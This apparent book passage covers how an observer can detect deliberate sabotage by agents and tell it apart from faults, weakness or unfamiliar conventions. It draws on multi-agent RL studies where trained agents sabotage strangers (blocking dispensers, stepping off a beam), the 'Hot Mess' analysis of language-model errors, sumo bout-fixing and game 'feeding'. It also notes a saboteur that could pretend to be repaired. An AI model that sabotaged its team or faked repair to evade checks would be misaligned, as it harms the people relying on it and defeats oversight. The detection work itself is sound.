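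*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) calls the secret signs that make this possible "handshakes". Its example comes from Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks make and deliver soup. One cook puts a plate in a strange place. A cook from the same team knows to pick it up, while a stranger goes on fetching onions. If the plate hasn't moved, the first cook sabotages the rest of the game.

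A scout could do the same over ten rounds of the door game. It tells the truth in round one and listens for its partner to knock on the wall. In the other nine rounds, it stays honest if it heard a knock and otherwise picks its words by coin flip. It scores 10 with a partner that knocks and an average of 5.5 with one that doesn't.

### Hiding the partner's identity

Cui and colleagues' remedy was to stop the agent from knowing who its partner is. Their method, ADVERSITY, starts with an existing agent and trains a new one to play differently:

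1. Before each move, the program picks the new agent's partner at random. The partner is either the existing agent or a copy of the new one.
2. The program invents a set of hidden cards that fits everything the new agent has seen. It does this as if the existing agent had made all the earlier moves or, if the partner is a copy, as if an earlier version of the new agent had made them.
3. The new agent and its partner each make a move in this invented game.
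4. Points count against the new agent if its partner was the existing agent, and in its favor if its partner was a copy.

The same history can come before either partner, so the new agent can't use it to decide whether to cooperate. The method produced strong Hanabi agents with distinct styles. It requires a game in which players take turns, see one another's moves and have hidden information, because without hidden information there are no conventions to invent.

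Sarkar and colleagues designed mixed play for games in which everything is visible. A training game begins with a random mixture of moves from self-play and cross-play. At a random moment, it switches without warning to pure self-play, and points count only after the switch. An agent that has seen its partner fail a handshake may therefore still get to play for its own team's points, which it would lose by sabotaging the game.

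They tested this in a game called Balance Beam, where two players on a line of five positions score by moving to the same position. Stepping off the line ends the game with a large penalty. They trained one agent normally and a second to be incompatible with it, varying the weight on mixed play between runs.

| Weight on mixed play | Second agent's self-play score | Cross-play score with the first agent | Cross-play games in which a player stepped off |
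|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% |

With no mixed play, the second agent sabotaged some of the games, giving up part of its own team's score to do so. With a mixed-play weight of 0.5, it scored perfectly in self-play and learned a different convention. With a weight of 1, it began to copy the first agent, and the two played perfectly together in 24% of games.

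Sarkar and colleagues then used mixed play to generate eight Overcooked conventions and trained an agent on all of them. With 25 human partners, the agent averaged 3.68 points, compared with 3.25 for people who played with a human expert. The moves of 20 partners were closest to one convention, those of three to another and those of two to a third, and nobody followed a single convention throughout. An observer can therefore expect some variety even among loyal people doing the same simple job.

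### A game in which hiding identity does not help

Lauffer and colleagues found that sabotage can survive both remedies. In a small Overcooked kitchen, agents trained with mixed play scored 220 with their own partners and 2 with strangers. On video, the agents stood in front of the plate dispenser so that the stranger couldn't finish a dish.

Lauffer and colleagues explain the failure with a one-move game. Player X picks a row, player Y picks a column, and both receive the number in that cell.

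| | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| **B** | 0 | −1 | 1 |

Suppose a program is designed to find two teams that do well on their own and badly when mixed, by maximizing total self-play score minus total cross-play score. The sensible solution is for one team to play A and C and the other to play B and E. Each team then scores 1 and both mixed teams score 0, so the result is 2. But if the first team's player Y switches from C to D, that team still scores 0.9 and one of the mixed teams falls to −1, which raises the result to 2.9.

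D is worse than C whatever player X does, so choosing it is sabotage. Nothing happens before the choice, so player Y has no history from which to recognize its partner, and hiding the partner's identity makes no difference.

Lauffer and colleagues instead require every policy $\pi$ to be a best response to at least one possible partner $\pi'$:

$$\pi \in BR(\pi') \quad \text{for some } \pi'.$$

D fails this requirement because C is always better. C and E both pass.

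To enforce the rule, their method, rational policy gradient, gives each agent a training partner called a manipulator. The agent learns only to score well with its manipulator, apart from a little practice with the other agents. The manipulator behaves so that the agent, by adapting to it, learns a convention that clashes with the other agents'. After training, the program discards the manipulators. Lauffer and colleagues have not proved that the method's policies always satisfy the rule, but in the small kitchen its agents scored 240 both with their own partners and with strangers. They conclude that this kitchen offers very little room for truly different strategies, and that the earlier low scores came from sabotage.

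A partner that means no harm but follows a different convention can do just as much damage if the agent can't adapt. Lauffer and colleagues took an agent that scored 240 in self-play in the same kitchen and used their method to search for a partner it would do badly with. The agent had learned to walk around the kitchen clockwise, and the search found a partner that walked counterclockwise. The two cooks stood face to face, each waiting for the other to move, and scored 4.6. An observer who saw only the scores could hardly tell this pair from the pair at the plate dispenser.

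The counterclockwise cook would do well with a partner that shared its habit, but the program selected it because it clashed with this partner. A teammate that picked its convention for that reason would be a saboteur, even though its excellent record with other partners would be genuine.

### Competence in every state

Wang and colleagues apply their competence threshold, $K$, to the states that come up during play as well as to the start of the game. A teammate with policy $\pi$ is competent in a state $s$ if

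$$V(s \mid \pi, BR(\pi)) \ge K.$$

Its best response must therefore still be able to earn at least $K$ from $s$ onward, although the stranger actually playing may score far less. If a training partner meets this threshold, Wang and colleagues consider a low score with a stranger desirable, because it means the stranger has a convention to learn.

The observer has to check what the best partner could achieve from the states that strangers reach, as well as from the start of the game. A best response to the scout that waits for a knock always knocks, so the two score 10 out of 10. They never reach the situation in which nobody has knocked, so what the scout would do there doesn't affect this score. A stranger reaches that situation in round one, and from then on no partner can average more than 4.5 points in the nine remaining rounds.

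Lauffer and colleagues' rule has the same gap if applied only from the start, since the knock scout is a best response to a partner that knocks. In the door game, the rule excludes no scout. A partner that ignores the scout and guesses scores 0.5 whatever the scout says, so every scout is a best response to it.

Wang and colleagues tested their criterion in a five-round game with the actions H, T and S. The team scores 1 for a round if both players pick H or both pick T, and 0 if one picks H and the other T. If either picks S, the team loses a point and the game ends. Suppose a teammate always starts with H, and a stranger starts with T. If the teammate simply prefers H, a partner who replaced the stranger after that round could still earn 4 points. If the teammate reacts to the mismatch by picking S, no replacement can earn more than −1.

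They trained teammates to maximize the gap between the best partner's score and a particular stranger's score. When they measured the gap only from the start of the game, the teammate was almost certain to pick S in over a third of the 341 possible situations. Adding a reward for the best partner's score from the start helped, but at the highest weight they tried, the average probability of S was still 0.21. When they applied both the gap and the reward to states reached during play, including those reached with the stranger, they could bring the probability to zero.

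They also prove a minimum level of competence for teammates trained this way. If $\Lambda$ is the total weight on the best partner's score, then

$$\text{average best-partner return} \ge \frac{\Lambda}{\Lambda+2}R_{\max} + \frac{2}{\Lambda+2}R_{\min}.$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the highest average return any teammate could reach with its best partner, and $R_{\min}$ is the lowest any teammate could reach with the stranger. If these are 1 and 0, a weight of 2 guarantees an average of 0.5, and a weight of 8 guarantees 0.8. The guarantee applies to an average over the states that come up in training, so a teammate could still commit sabotage in a rare state. If that state made up 1% of the average, ruining it would lower the average by only 0.01.

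Wang and colleagues tested the finished teammates for handshakes by making each one's best partner act at random some of the time. In an apple-collecting game, scores barely changed even when 40% of the partner's actions were random. A partner acting at random that often would often miss a secret sign, so this is good evidence that handshakes were at least uncommon. However, the scores are averages over many teammates, so one teammate with a handshake would not have changed them much.

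### Applying the test to the scouts

The table shows how six scouts do in the ten-round game. The stranger trusts every word, expects the usual code and never knocks. In the last column, the stranger plays round one and the best possible partner then takes over.

| Scout | Average score with the stranger | Best partner from the start (out of 10) | Best partner after round one (out of 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
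| Partner's-side code | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Reversed sensor | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Saboteur that always lies | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Misread clues | 6 | 6 | 5.4 |
| Saboteur that flips a coin | 5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Saboteur that waits for a knock | 5.5 | 10 | 4.5 |

Suppose an observer sets the passing mark at 80% of the points still available. The scout with the partner's-side code passes and the scout that misreads clues fails, so the test distinguishes an unfamiliar convention from weak skill. The knock scout passes at the start but fails after round one. The saboteur that always lies passes both times, because a partner can open the opposite door.

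A saboteur that lies with probability $q$ gives a trusting partner a score of $1-q$ per round. A partner that knows $q$ can score

$$\max(q,\, 1-q),$$

by opening the opposite door whenever $q$ is above one half. Lying 80% of the time leaves the trusting partner with 0.2 and allows the informed one 0.8, which is just enough to pass. A saboteur that wants to be useless to everyone has to set $q$ to one half, and then it does less harm to a partner that trusts it. Changing the code from round to round by a fixed rule doesn't help it either, since the best partner knows the rule.

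The test works better when the harm is physical or permanent. No partner can win back lives lost in Hanabi or get a plate past a cook who won't move, so an agent that loses lives or blocks the way fails the test in the states where it does so. But an agent can fail without being a saboteur. The scout that misreads clues is one example, and Wang and colleagues' robot chef is another if its permanent stop is only a safety feature.

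### What it costs to find the best partner

In the door game, the partner can easily find the best response by recording where the supplies were after each word, then going to the place where they were more often after that word. Finding the best response is harder in a game like Hanabi, where each move changes the choices that follow. Researchers usually have to train a new agent by having it play with the teammate repeatedly. In Yokai, a single training run took Wolski and colleagues up to nine hours on a graphics processor.

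The result is only an estimate. Wang and colleagues checked their estimates by training new partners for five teammates in an Overcooked kitchen, with twice as much practice as the original partners had. The average score was almost the same with both sets of partners, but individual scores differed widely. One teammate scored 113 with its original partner and 137 with the new one, so whether it met a threshold of 130 would have depended on the partner. Another scored 178 with its original partner and 149 with the new one, despite the extra practice.

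The search for a compatible partner is more likely to miss a competent teammate than to credit an incapable one. If the teammate scores well with any partner, over enough games to rule out luck, then it is capable of playing well. If the search finds no such partner, the teammate may be incapable or hostile, or the search may have missed the teammate's convention. An observer who treats a failed search as evidence of sabotage will tend to accuse the teammates with the most unusual conventions, because their best partners are the hardest to find.

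Training a partner also requires a teammate that will play thousands of games or more, and a way to start games from the states that strangers reach. An engineer can meet both requirements with a copy of a program, but not with a human colleague. It is easier to watch the teammate play with its usual partner. Bard and colleagues recommend giving an agent ten such games to study before it joins an unfamiliar team. To check for handshakes as well, an observer can let a stranger begin the game and then swap in the usual partner. If the score recovers, the stranger probably didn't know the convention. If it doesn't, the teammate may be sabotaging the game, or the usual partner may not know how to play from a position it has never seen. Wang and colleagues avoid this second problem by training their best partners from such positions too.

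## Consistent harm to the team's objective as evidence

An observer who can't test a teammate with other partners can still examine the teammate's record with its current partner. If the teammate is a scout, one wrong report is very weak evidence, but if its reports are wrong week after week, something is pushing its choices in one direction. To learn from this record, the observer needs a score for each decision and a prediction of how a malicious, faulty, incompetent or unconventional scout would score.

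### Scoring a decision

The team's final score mixes a teammate's choices with luck and with everyone else's choices. The advantage of an action isolates the choice. It is how much better or worse the action is for the team return than the average action of a reference policy in the same situation:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a'} \pi_{\text{ref}}(a' \mid s)\, Q(s,a').$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the return the team can expect if the agent takes action $a$ in situation $s$ and play then continues as usual. In the door game, suppose the partner trusts the scout and the reference policy is a coin flip, which earns 0.5 on average. Naming the correct door has an advantage of +0.5, and naming the wrong one has an advantage of −0.5. If the partner will open the left-hand door whatever the scout says, naming either door has an advantage of 0, and the episode doesn't affect the scout's record.

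The score is fairer if $Q$ reflects what the scout could see at the time. Suppose that, judging by the tracks, the left-hand room has an 80% chance of holding the supplies. Saying "left" has an advantage of +0.3 and saying "right" has −0.3. A scout that says "left" still scores +0.3 even if the supplies turn out to be on the right.

The advantage also depends on the partner. The scout with the partner's-side code scores −0.5 every time with its present partner, but would score +0.5 with one that knew the code. A negative advantage therefore measures harm to the team as it now plays. In a complicated game the observer also has to estimate $Q$, and the estimates tend to be worst for unusual moves, which are also the most likely to arouse suspicion.

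### From scores to a likelihood ratio

A simple model of a teammate makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its advantage times a number $\beta$:

$$P(a \mid s, \beta) = \frac{e^{\beta A(s,a)}}{Z(s,\beta)}, \qquad Z(s,\beta) = \sum_{a'} e^{\beta A(s,a')}.$$

A teammate favors actions that help the team when $\beta$ is above zero, chooses at random when $\beta$ is zero, and favors actions that harm the team when $\beta$ is below zero. With two doors, the probability of naming the correct one is $1/(1+e^{-\beta})$, the same curve as in Ortega and Legg's model of friends and foes. A scout that is right 60% of the time has $\beta = 0.41$, and one right 30% of the time has $\beta = -0.85$.

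The likelihood ratio compares two values of $\beta$, say $\beta_1$ for a saboteur and $\beta_0$ for an honest scout. If each choice depends only on the situation and on $\beta$, the probabilities of separate choices multiply, so after many decisions the ratio is

$$\Lambda = \prod_t \frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, \beta_1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, \beta_0)} = \exp\Big[(\beta_1 - \beta_0)\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\Big] \prod_t \frac{Z(s_t,\beta_0)}{Z(s_t,\beta_1)}.$$

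The teammate's choices enter this formula only through their total advantage. The $Z$ terms depend on the options it had in each situation. Since $\beta_1$ is smaller than $\beta_0$, a more negative total makes sabotage more probable.

### Three scouts and two records

Suppose a scout may be weak and right 60% of the time, have a randomly faulty sensor and be right 50% of the time, or be a saboteur that mixes in some truth and is right 30% of the time. Each correct word multiplies the ratio of saboteur to weak scout by 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. Each wrong word multiplies it by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. After 7 correct words in 20, the ratio is

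$$0.5^{7} \times 1.75^{13} \approx 11.3.$$

The same record favors the saboteur over the faulty scout by only 2.2 to 1.

Saboteurs may be rare, so the observer has to multiply the likelihood for each kind of scout by its base rate, which is how common that kind was before anyone saw the record. Scaling the results to add up to 100% gives the probabilities in the table. An observer who left out the base rates would probably accuse the scout.

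| Scout | Base rate | After 7 correct in 20 | After 35 correct in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 89% | 59% | 0.04% |
| Randomly faulty | 10% | 34% | 16% |
| Saboteur | 1% | 7% | 84% |

The scout is right 35% of the time in both records. After 20 words it is still most likely a weak scout on a bad run, and about 13 of every 14 scouts expelled on such a record would be innocent. After 100 words a bad run is no longer believable. Almost all the remaining doubt is about whether the scout has a faulty sensor, because 35% is not far from a coin flip. A scout that was right more than about 40% of the time would fit the faulty sensor better than this saboteur, however long the record.

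The base rates still matter after 100 words. If only one scout in 1,000 were a saboteur, and weak scouts made up the difference, the probability of sabotage would be 35% instead of 84%. Observers rarely know these rates well, so it makes sense to try several and see whether the decision changes.

The calculation also counts every word as separate evidence. That makes the evidence look stronger than it is if a single accident caused many of the errors, as it did with Ankr's 39 validators.

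### Random errors and consistent ones

The faulty scout's errors are random, while the saboteur's lean one way. Statisticians separate these two parts of an error as variance and bias. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied the idea to language models, asking whether they fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving inconsistently. They put the same question to a model many times and split its error:

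$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}.$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one, and variance is the spread of its answers around their average. Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same errors every time and 1 if all of its error comes from inconsistency.

We can score the scout's word as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If the scout is right with probability $p$ each time it sees the same clues, its squared bias is $(1-p)^2$, its variance is $p(1-p)$ and its error is $1-p$.

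| Scout | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right 60% of the time on any clues | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.6 |
| Always right on 60% of clues, always wrong on the rest | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Saboteur that flips a coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Saboteur that is right 30% of the time | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.3 |
| Reversed sensor | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Saboteur that always lies | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The top two scouts are both right 60% of the time, but they fail differently. The second might always misread footprints, in which case its errors would be completely consistent but honest. The saboteur that flips a coin is about as inconsistent as the ordinary weak scout.

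Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which were current in the summer of 2025. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs checked by automatic tests, and questions about safety-related attitudes. They collected at least 30 attempts at each task. When asked a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt. They chose this example because it was among the most variable, but it shows the risk of inferring a goal from a single answer.

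The clearest finding was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also compared long and short attempts at the same question. The long attempts were much less consistent, although about equally accurate. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions could produce this result, because a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can.

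Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones, where results were noisy, consistency stayed the same or fell. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a curved surface. As model size increased, bias fell faster than variance, meaning the models learned where to go sooner than they learned to get there reliably.

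Averaging several answers reduces their variance but not their bias. With 320 answers per question from o4-mini, Hägele and colleagues found that the variance of an average was inversely proportional to the number of answers in it. An observer could test a scout by showing it the same clues 101 times and taking the majority answer. If errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time for a weak scout that is right 60% of the time on those clues, and almost always wrong for a saboteur that is right 30% of the time. This test is practical only when wrong answers do no harm while it runs.

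### Consistent harm without malice

Hägele and colleagues compare inconsistent failures to industrial accidents, such as an AI that intends to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry. They associate consistent failures with the pursuit of a wrong goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that bias can come from a lack of ability as well as from a bad goal. A broken model that gives the same answer to every question is perfectly consistent. Hägele and colleagues accepted some of the criticism and offered "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they had measured.

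The objection matters a great deal for accusations of sabotage. The scout with the reversed sensor has the largest possible bias and no variance, but even a partly reversed sensor would change the earlier result substantially. Suppose one scout in 100 is loyal but has a loose connection that shows the wrong door 70% of the time, and there are correspondingly fewer weak scouts. If a scout gives 35 correct words in 100, sabotage and a loose connection are now equally probable, at about 46% each. The earlier calculation put sabotage at 84% because it did not include a loose connection among the possible explanations.

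A scout can also misread its objective. Suppose its instructions say to find "the clear room", and the scout takes this to mean the empty one. Even though it sees and reasons well, it sends its partner to the wrong room every time. For trained systems, Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between the model's behavior and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the designers intended. The scout has only the second kind. Like a saboteur, it would do more harm if it were more skilled, but correcting the instruction would fix it.

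### Malice without consistent harm

A saboteur may lie only once. Suppose 99 episodes are worth 1 point each and one is worth 1,000. A scout that lies only in the 1,000-point episode is right 99% of the time, but its team loses 1,000 of the 1,099 points. Counting wrong words would rank this scout above every honest scout described so far.

Weighting each advantage by the points at stake reveals the damage, because the total becomes 49.5 − 500 = −450.5. But it can also make the observer far too sure of the cause. Taken literally, the exponential model gives a loyal scout with a $\beta$ of 0.41 about one chance in $10^{176}$ of erring when 1,000 points are at stake, and no real scout is that reliable. If an honest scout errs at least 1% of the time however much is at stake, one wrong word can favor sabotage by at most 100 to 1. With a 1% base rate of sabotage, the odds of sabotage are then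 at most about even.

### Harm that follows the stakes

The timing of errors can be more informative than their number. Suppose 10 of 100 episodes are especially valuable, and two scouts each make 10 errors. One scout's errors are scattered, and the other's fall on exactly the 10 valuable episodes. If errors had nothing to do with value, the chance of the second pattern would be

$$\frac{1}{\binom{100}{10}} \approx \frac{1}{17 \text{ trillion}}.$$

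Even five or more errors among the valuable episodes would happen by chance in only about one in 1,500 such records. Both scouts are right 90% of the time, so their average accuracy can't tell them apart.

The exponential model predicts how accuracy changes as the value of an episode increases. The last row of the table describes a loyal scout whose sensor is reversed.

| Scout | 1 point at stake | 2 points | 4 points |
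|---|---|---|---|
| Weak but loyal | 60% | 69% | 84% |
| Randomly faulty | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Saboteur | 30% | 16% | 3% |
| Weak and loyal, reversed sensor | 40% | 31% | 16% |

A saboteur takes more care to do damage when more is at stake, so its errors increase with the stakes. A loyal scout with a reversed sensor shows the same pattern, because it follows the display more carefully then and is wrong more often. A link between errors and stakes is therefore good evidence against random faults, but it does not remove the minus sign ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described.

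Ordinary causes can produce the same link. Important decisions are often harder, and people can make more mistakes under pressure. A sensor that fails in the cold does most of its damage on cold nights, when the team most needs supplies. The observer should compare decisions that differ in importance but are otherwise alike, such as cold nights when the team is short of supplies and cold nights when it has plenty.

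Innocent explanations are less plausible when a teammate's errors bring it private gain. If a scout's errors become more common whenever a rival team has offered it a reward, swapped wires are an unlikely cause, because the offer wouldn't affect the wiring. Such a pattern suggests that the scout chose its errors, possibly out of greed.

### Thrown bouts in sumo

The economists Duggan and Levitt (2002) used this reasoning to find cheating in Japanese sumo wrestling. Sumo is not a team game, but a wrestler who throws a bout, like a hidden saboteur, fails on purpose at something he is supposed to be attempting. Their paper, *Winning Isn't Everything*, covers more than 32,000 bouts between 281 elite wrestlers from January 1989 to January 2000.

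Each sumo wrestler has 15 bouts in a tournament. A wrestler with eight or more wins rises in the rankings, and one with seven or fewer falls. The eighth win was worth about 11 places, compared with about 3 for any other win. Duggan and Levitt put the value of one place at roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler who entered the last day with seven wins therefore stood to gain much more from a win than an opponent who already had eight would lose from a defeat, so the two could both benefit from a deal to fix the bout.

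If all wrestlers were equally good and all bouts independent, 19.6% would finish with seven wins and 19.6% with eight. The actual figures were 12.2% and 26.0%. On day 11, wrestlers who had not yet reached eight wins but still could won no more often than expected. They won about 5 percentage points more often than expected on day 12, 11 on day 13, 15 on day 14 and 25 on day 15.

A wrestler who needs a win may simply try harder, so none of this proves cheating. Duggan and Levitt therefore looked at what happened when the same two wrestlers met again. The table shows how often the wrestler who had needed the win won the pair's other bouts. Each figure is the difference, in percentage points, from his win rate in their bouts at least three meetings before the crucial one.

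| Meeting | If he had won the crucial bout | If he had lost it |
|---|---|---|
| One or two meetings before | +2.0 | −4.1 |
| Next meeting after | −8.2 | −5.6 |
| Second meeting after | +3.1 | −6.1 |

Wrestlers who had won the crucial bout did badly the next time they met the same opponent and then returned to normal, while those who had lost it showed no such dip. A returned favor explains both the crucial win and the poor result in the rematch, whereas extra effort would explain only the win. Wrestlers gave back only about two-thirds of the extra wins in the rematches, so Duggan and Levitt suspected that they also paid in some other way, perhaps in cash.

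Other patterns supported the same conclusion. The extra wins disappeared when the opponent was competing for a prize and so had his own reason to win. They also disappeared in three tournaments held while the press was covering allegations of rigging. Pairs of stables, the training houses where wrestlers live, seemed to have mutual arrangements. If wrestlers from two stables did unusually well in crucial bouts against each other, another wrestler from either stable was likely to do well too.

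The evidence was weaker for two predictions, that wrestlers who met often would find it easier to keep a bargain and that those about to retire would find it harder. The summary of an earlier version of Duggan and Levitt's paper reported both effects, but neither was statistically significant in the published version.

The evidence that sumo wrestlers throw bouts is much stronger than the evidence against any one wrestler. If half of the crucial bouts on day 15 were rigged, as Duggan and Levitt estimate, and the honest half were even contests, wrestlers who needed the win would get it 75% of the time. A person who accused every beaten opponent of throwing the bout would be wrong about one-third of them.

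Better evidence came in 2011, when police investigating gambling found text messages about rigged bouts on wrestlers' phones. *Sumo event halted over bout-fixing* (McNeill, 2011) reported that two top-division wrestlers and a retired coach admitted to throwing bouts for money. *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo* (Hori and Iwamoto) later extended the analysis to 390,000 bouts between 1988 and 2012. It found no sign of rigging among wrestlers-in-training, who had little to gain from it. Among elite wrestlers, rigging declined after 2000 and became undetectable after the scandal. The wrestlers punished in 2011 were on average those with the most suspicious results, so the statistics had been detecting real rigging.

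The wrestlers probably did not want to lose for its own sake, but they intended to lose in the same sense that the scout intends to fail when a rival pays him for each failure.

### Counting deaths in online games

Companies that run online team games have a similar problem with players who lose on purpose, but many of their detection rules count bad outcomes. Jin, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *ActorLens*, worked with the company behind *League of Legends: Wild Rift*, in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. Some players "feed" the enemy by getting killed deliberately, which makes the other team stronger. One rule treats a player's death as suspicious in any of these cases:

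- A defensive tower killed the player, who had done no damage to the opposing players.
- At least three opponents had damaged the player, who had not fought back.
- The damage the player had dealt was less than 40% of the damage received.

A player with more than three suspicious deaths counts as a feeder, though the published pseudocode sets the limit at three or more. Another rule flags anyone idle for at least 120 seconds.

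A beginner could easily die four times without doing much damage, and the rule doesn't account for whether the deaths mattered. Deliberate losers can also stay under the limits. One player, whom an expert judged to be losing on purpose, was idle for 111 seconds and then ran at an enemy tower to get killed. Jin and colleagues found that skilled saboteurs keep a normal record of kills and deaths but avoid decisive fights. In one match, a player kept killing minor computer-controlled enemies while their four teammates died in a battle over a dragon. A similar rule in sumo would flag the weakest wrestlers but miss a strong one who threw a single bout in 15.

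Jin and colleagues built a tool that shows inspectors a player's movements and compares them with the player's movements in earlier matches and with those of other people playing the same character. Twelve experts used it to sort 30 players each, half of them saboteurs, and got 74% right. The correct answers came from an inspector who had watched the videos, so this figure measures agreement with another person's judgment of intent. Saboteurs are also much rarer in ordinary play than in this test. If they made up 1% of the players under review and the experts were equally accurate with both groups, only about 3% of their accusations would be correct.

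A single absence from an important fight is also weak evidence. In *Towards an Exploratory Visual Analytics System for Griefer Identification in MOBA Games*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe a "support" player, whose job is to protect teammates, hunting monsters elsewhere during the fight that lost the match. They call this a clear sign of malicious intent, but a player with poor judgment might have done the same. It would be stronger evidence if the player usually joined minor fights and missed the decisive ones across many matches.

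Reports from teammates have the opposite weakness, since they tend to depend on whether the team won. Kwak, Blackburn and Han (2015), in *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games*, analyzed 10.9 million reports about 1.46 million players of the original *League of Legends*. Teams with an accused feeder won fewer than 15% of those matches. Feeding makes a team lose, but players also look for someone to blame after a loss. Experienced players who reviewed the cases pardoned 14–19% of the accused, depending on the region, even though most of these players had collected hundreds of reports before review.

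Kwak and colleagues also describe a motive for feeding that would affect when a player dies. A losing team can surrender if at least four of its five players vote for it. When a vote fails, a player who wanted to stop may start feeding to end the match sooner. An inspector could compare a player's deaths before and after failed votes. A beginner's deaths should be spread through the match, whereas those of a player trying to end it should increase sharply after the vote. Some of the increase might still come from players who have become discouraged and stopped concentrating.

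## Testing a suspect by changing its situation

An inspector who reviews a finished match can only compare it with other matches, but an observer who still works with the suspect can also change something and watch what the suspect does next. In the door game, no number of wrong answers can tell apart the scout with a reversed sensor, the scout with the partner's-side code and the saboteur that always lies, but giving the suspect a new sensor might. If the suspect then names the correct door, the old sensor was at fault. If it still names the wrong door, the partner can explain the code, and another wrong answer after that leaves only the saboteur.

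### Four changes to the door game

Each of these interventions changes one part of the scout's situation and leaves the rest alone:

- An engineer replaces the scout's sensor with one that gives correct readings.
- Somebody makes the task easier by hanging a large picture of the supplies on the correct door. The scout sees the picture through whatever sensor it has.
- The partner states the convention: "left" means the scout's own left.
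- The team pays the scout a bonus for every success, worth more to the scout than anything it gains from failure.

The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each scout sends its partner to the correct door.

| Scout | Before | New sensor | Easier task | Code explained | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed sensor | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Misread clues | 60 | 60 | 100 | 60 | 60 |
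| Partner's-side code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Careless | 70 | 70 | 100 | 70 | 95 |
| Selfish, wants the charger | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Saboteur that always lies | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Saboteur that flips a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Saboteur with a reversed sensor | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The faulty, weak and unconventional scouts each respond to only one of the four changes. But the bonus improves the careless scout, the selfish scout and two of the saboteurs, so a better score after a bonus shows that the scout could have done better before, but not why it didn't. Moving the charger to the empty room would distinguish the selfish scout from the saboteurs. A saboteur that cares more about failure than about any bonus would not respond to the bonus, and would look like a scout with an undiscovered fault.

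The saboteur with a reversed sensor has a perfect record until somebody repairs the sensor. An engineer who saw the score collapse might put the old sensor back, which would restore the score and hide the saboteur. It is better to leave each repair in place and make the next one. A loyal scout with both a reversed sensor and the partner's-side code would also get worse after the first repair, but it would recover after the second.

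Repairs can fail without anyone noticing. The new sensor may have swapped wires too, or the scout may not have heard the explanation. Suppose each repair fails 5% of the time, and that before the test the probability of sabotage was 1%, with the rest split evenly between a reversed sensor and an unfamiliar code. If the scout is still wrong after both repairs, the probability of sabotage is

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 2 \times 0.495 \times 0.05} \approx 17\%.$$

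If the scout is still wrong after the engineer tries a second sensor and the partner explains the code differently, the probability rises to about 80%, provided the failures are independent. Checking that the first repairs worked may be easier. The engineer can test the sensor on a known door, and the partner can avoid the code by asking the scout to point to a door.

All of this assumes that the saboteur keeps behaving as before. If it notices the new sensor, it could name the correct door for a while to seem repaired, but it would have to stop doing harm while it pretended.

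### Unwilling or unable to give food

Psychologists have used similar comparisons to study whether animals can tell why a person fails to help them. In a 2004 experiment by Josep Call and colleagues, a person repeatedly fed a chimpanzee through a glass panel and then, on some trials, did not. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* (Tomasello, 2022) describes how the experiment separated the person's apparent goal from their movements. The "unwilling" person stared at the food, ate it, or teased the chimpanzee with it. Each of these actions had two "unable" versions in which the food and the person's gaze moved in much the same way. In the versions matched to teasing, the person either dropped the food so that it rolled back or tried to push it through a hole that was too small.

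The chimpanzees were patient with the unable person and showed frustration or impatience with the unwilling one. With an unwilling person, they begged more, made more noise and left sooner, according to the summary in *‘Unwilling’ versus ‘unable’* (Canteloup and Meunier, 2017). Tomasello argues that the chimpanzees must have understood the person's goal, because the three unwilling actions had little else in common.

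Canteloup and Meunier ran a similar experiment with 15 Tonkean macaques, monkeys from Indonesia. Each macaque had six sessions, with one 30-second trial of each kind per session. In the unwilling trials, the experimenter moved a raisin back and forth near an open feeding hole but kept it out of reach. In the unable trials, she made the same movements, but a transparent shutter blocked the hole and her hand struck it. In the distracted trials, she left the raisin on the table and moved a pebble instead.

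| Behavior | Unwilling | Unable | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent trying to grab the item | 34.8% | 13.9% | 5.7% |
| Begging gestures per trial | 1.6 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Time spent looking elsewhere | 32.1% | 46.8% | 45.5% |
| Time spent threatening the experimenter | 0.48% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Time spent yawning or scratching | 2.3% | 2.8% | 5.0% |

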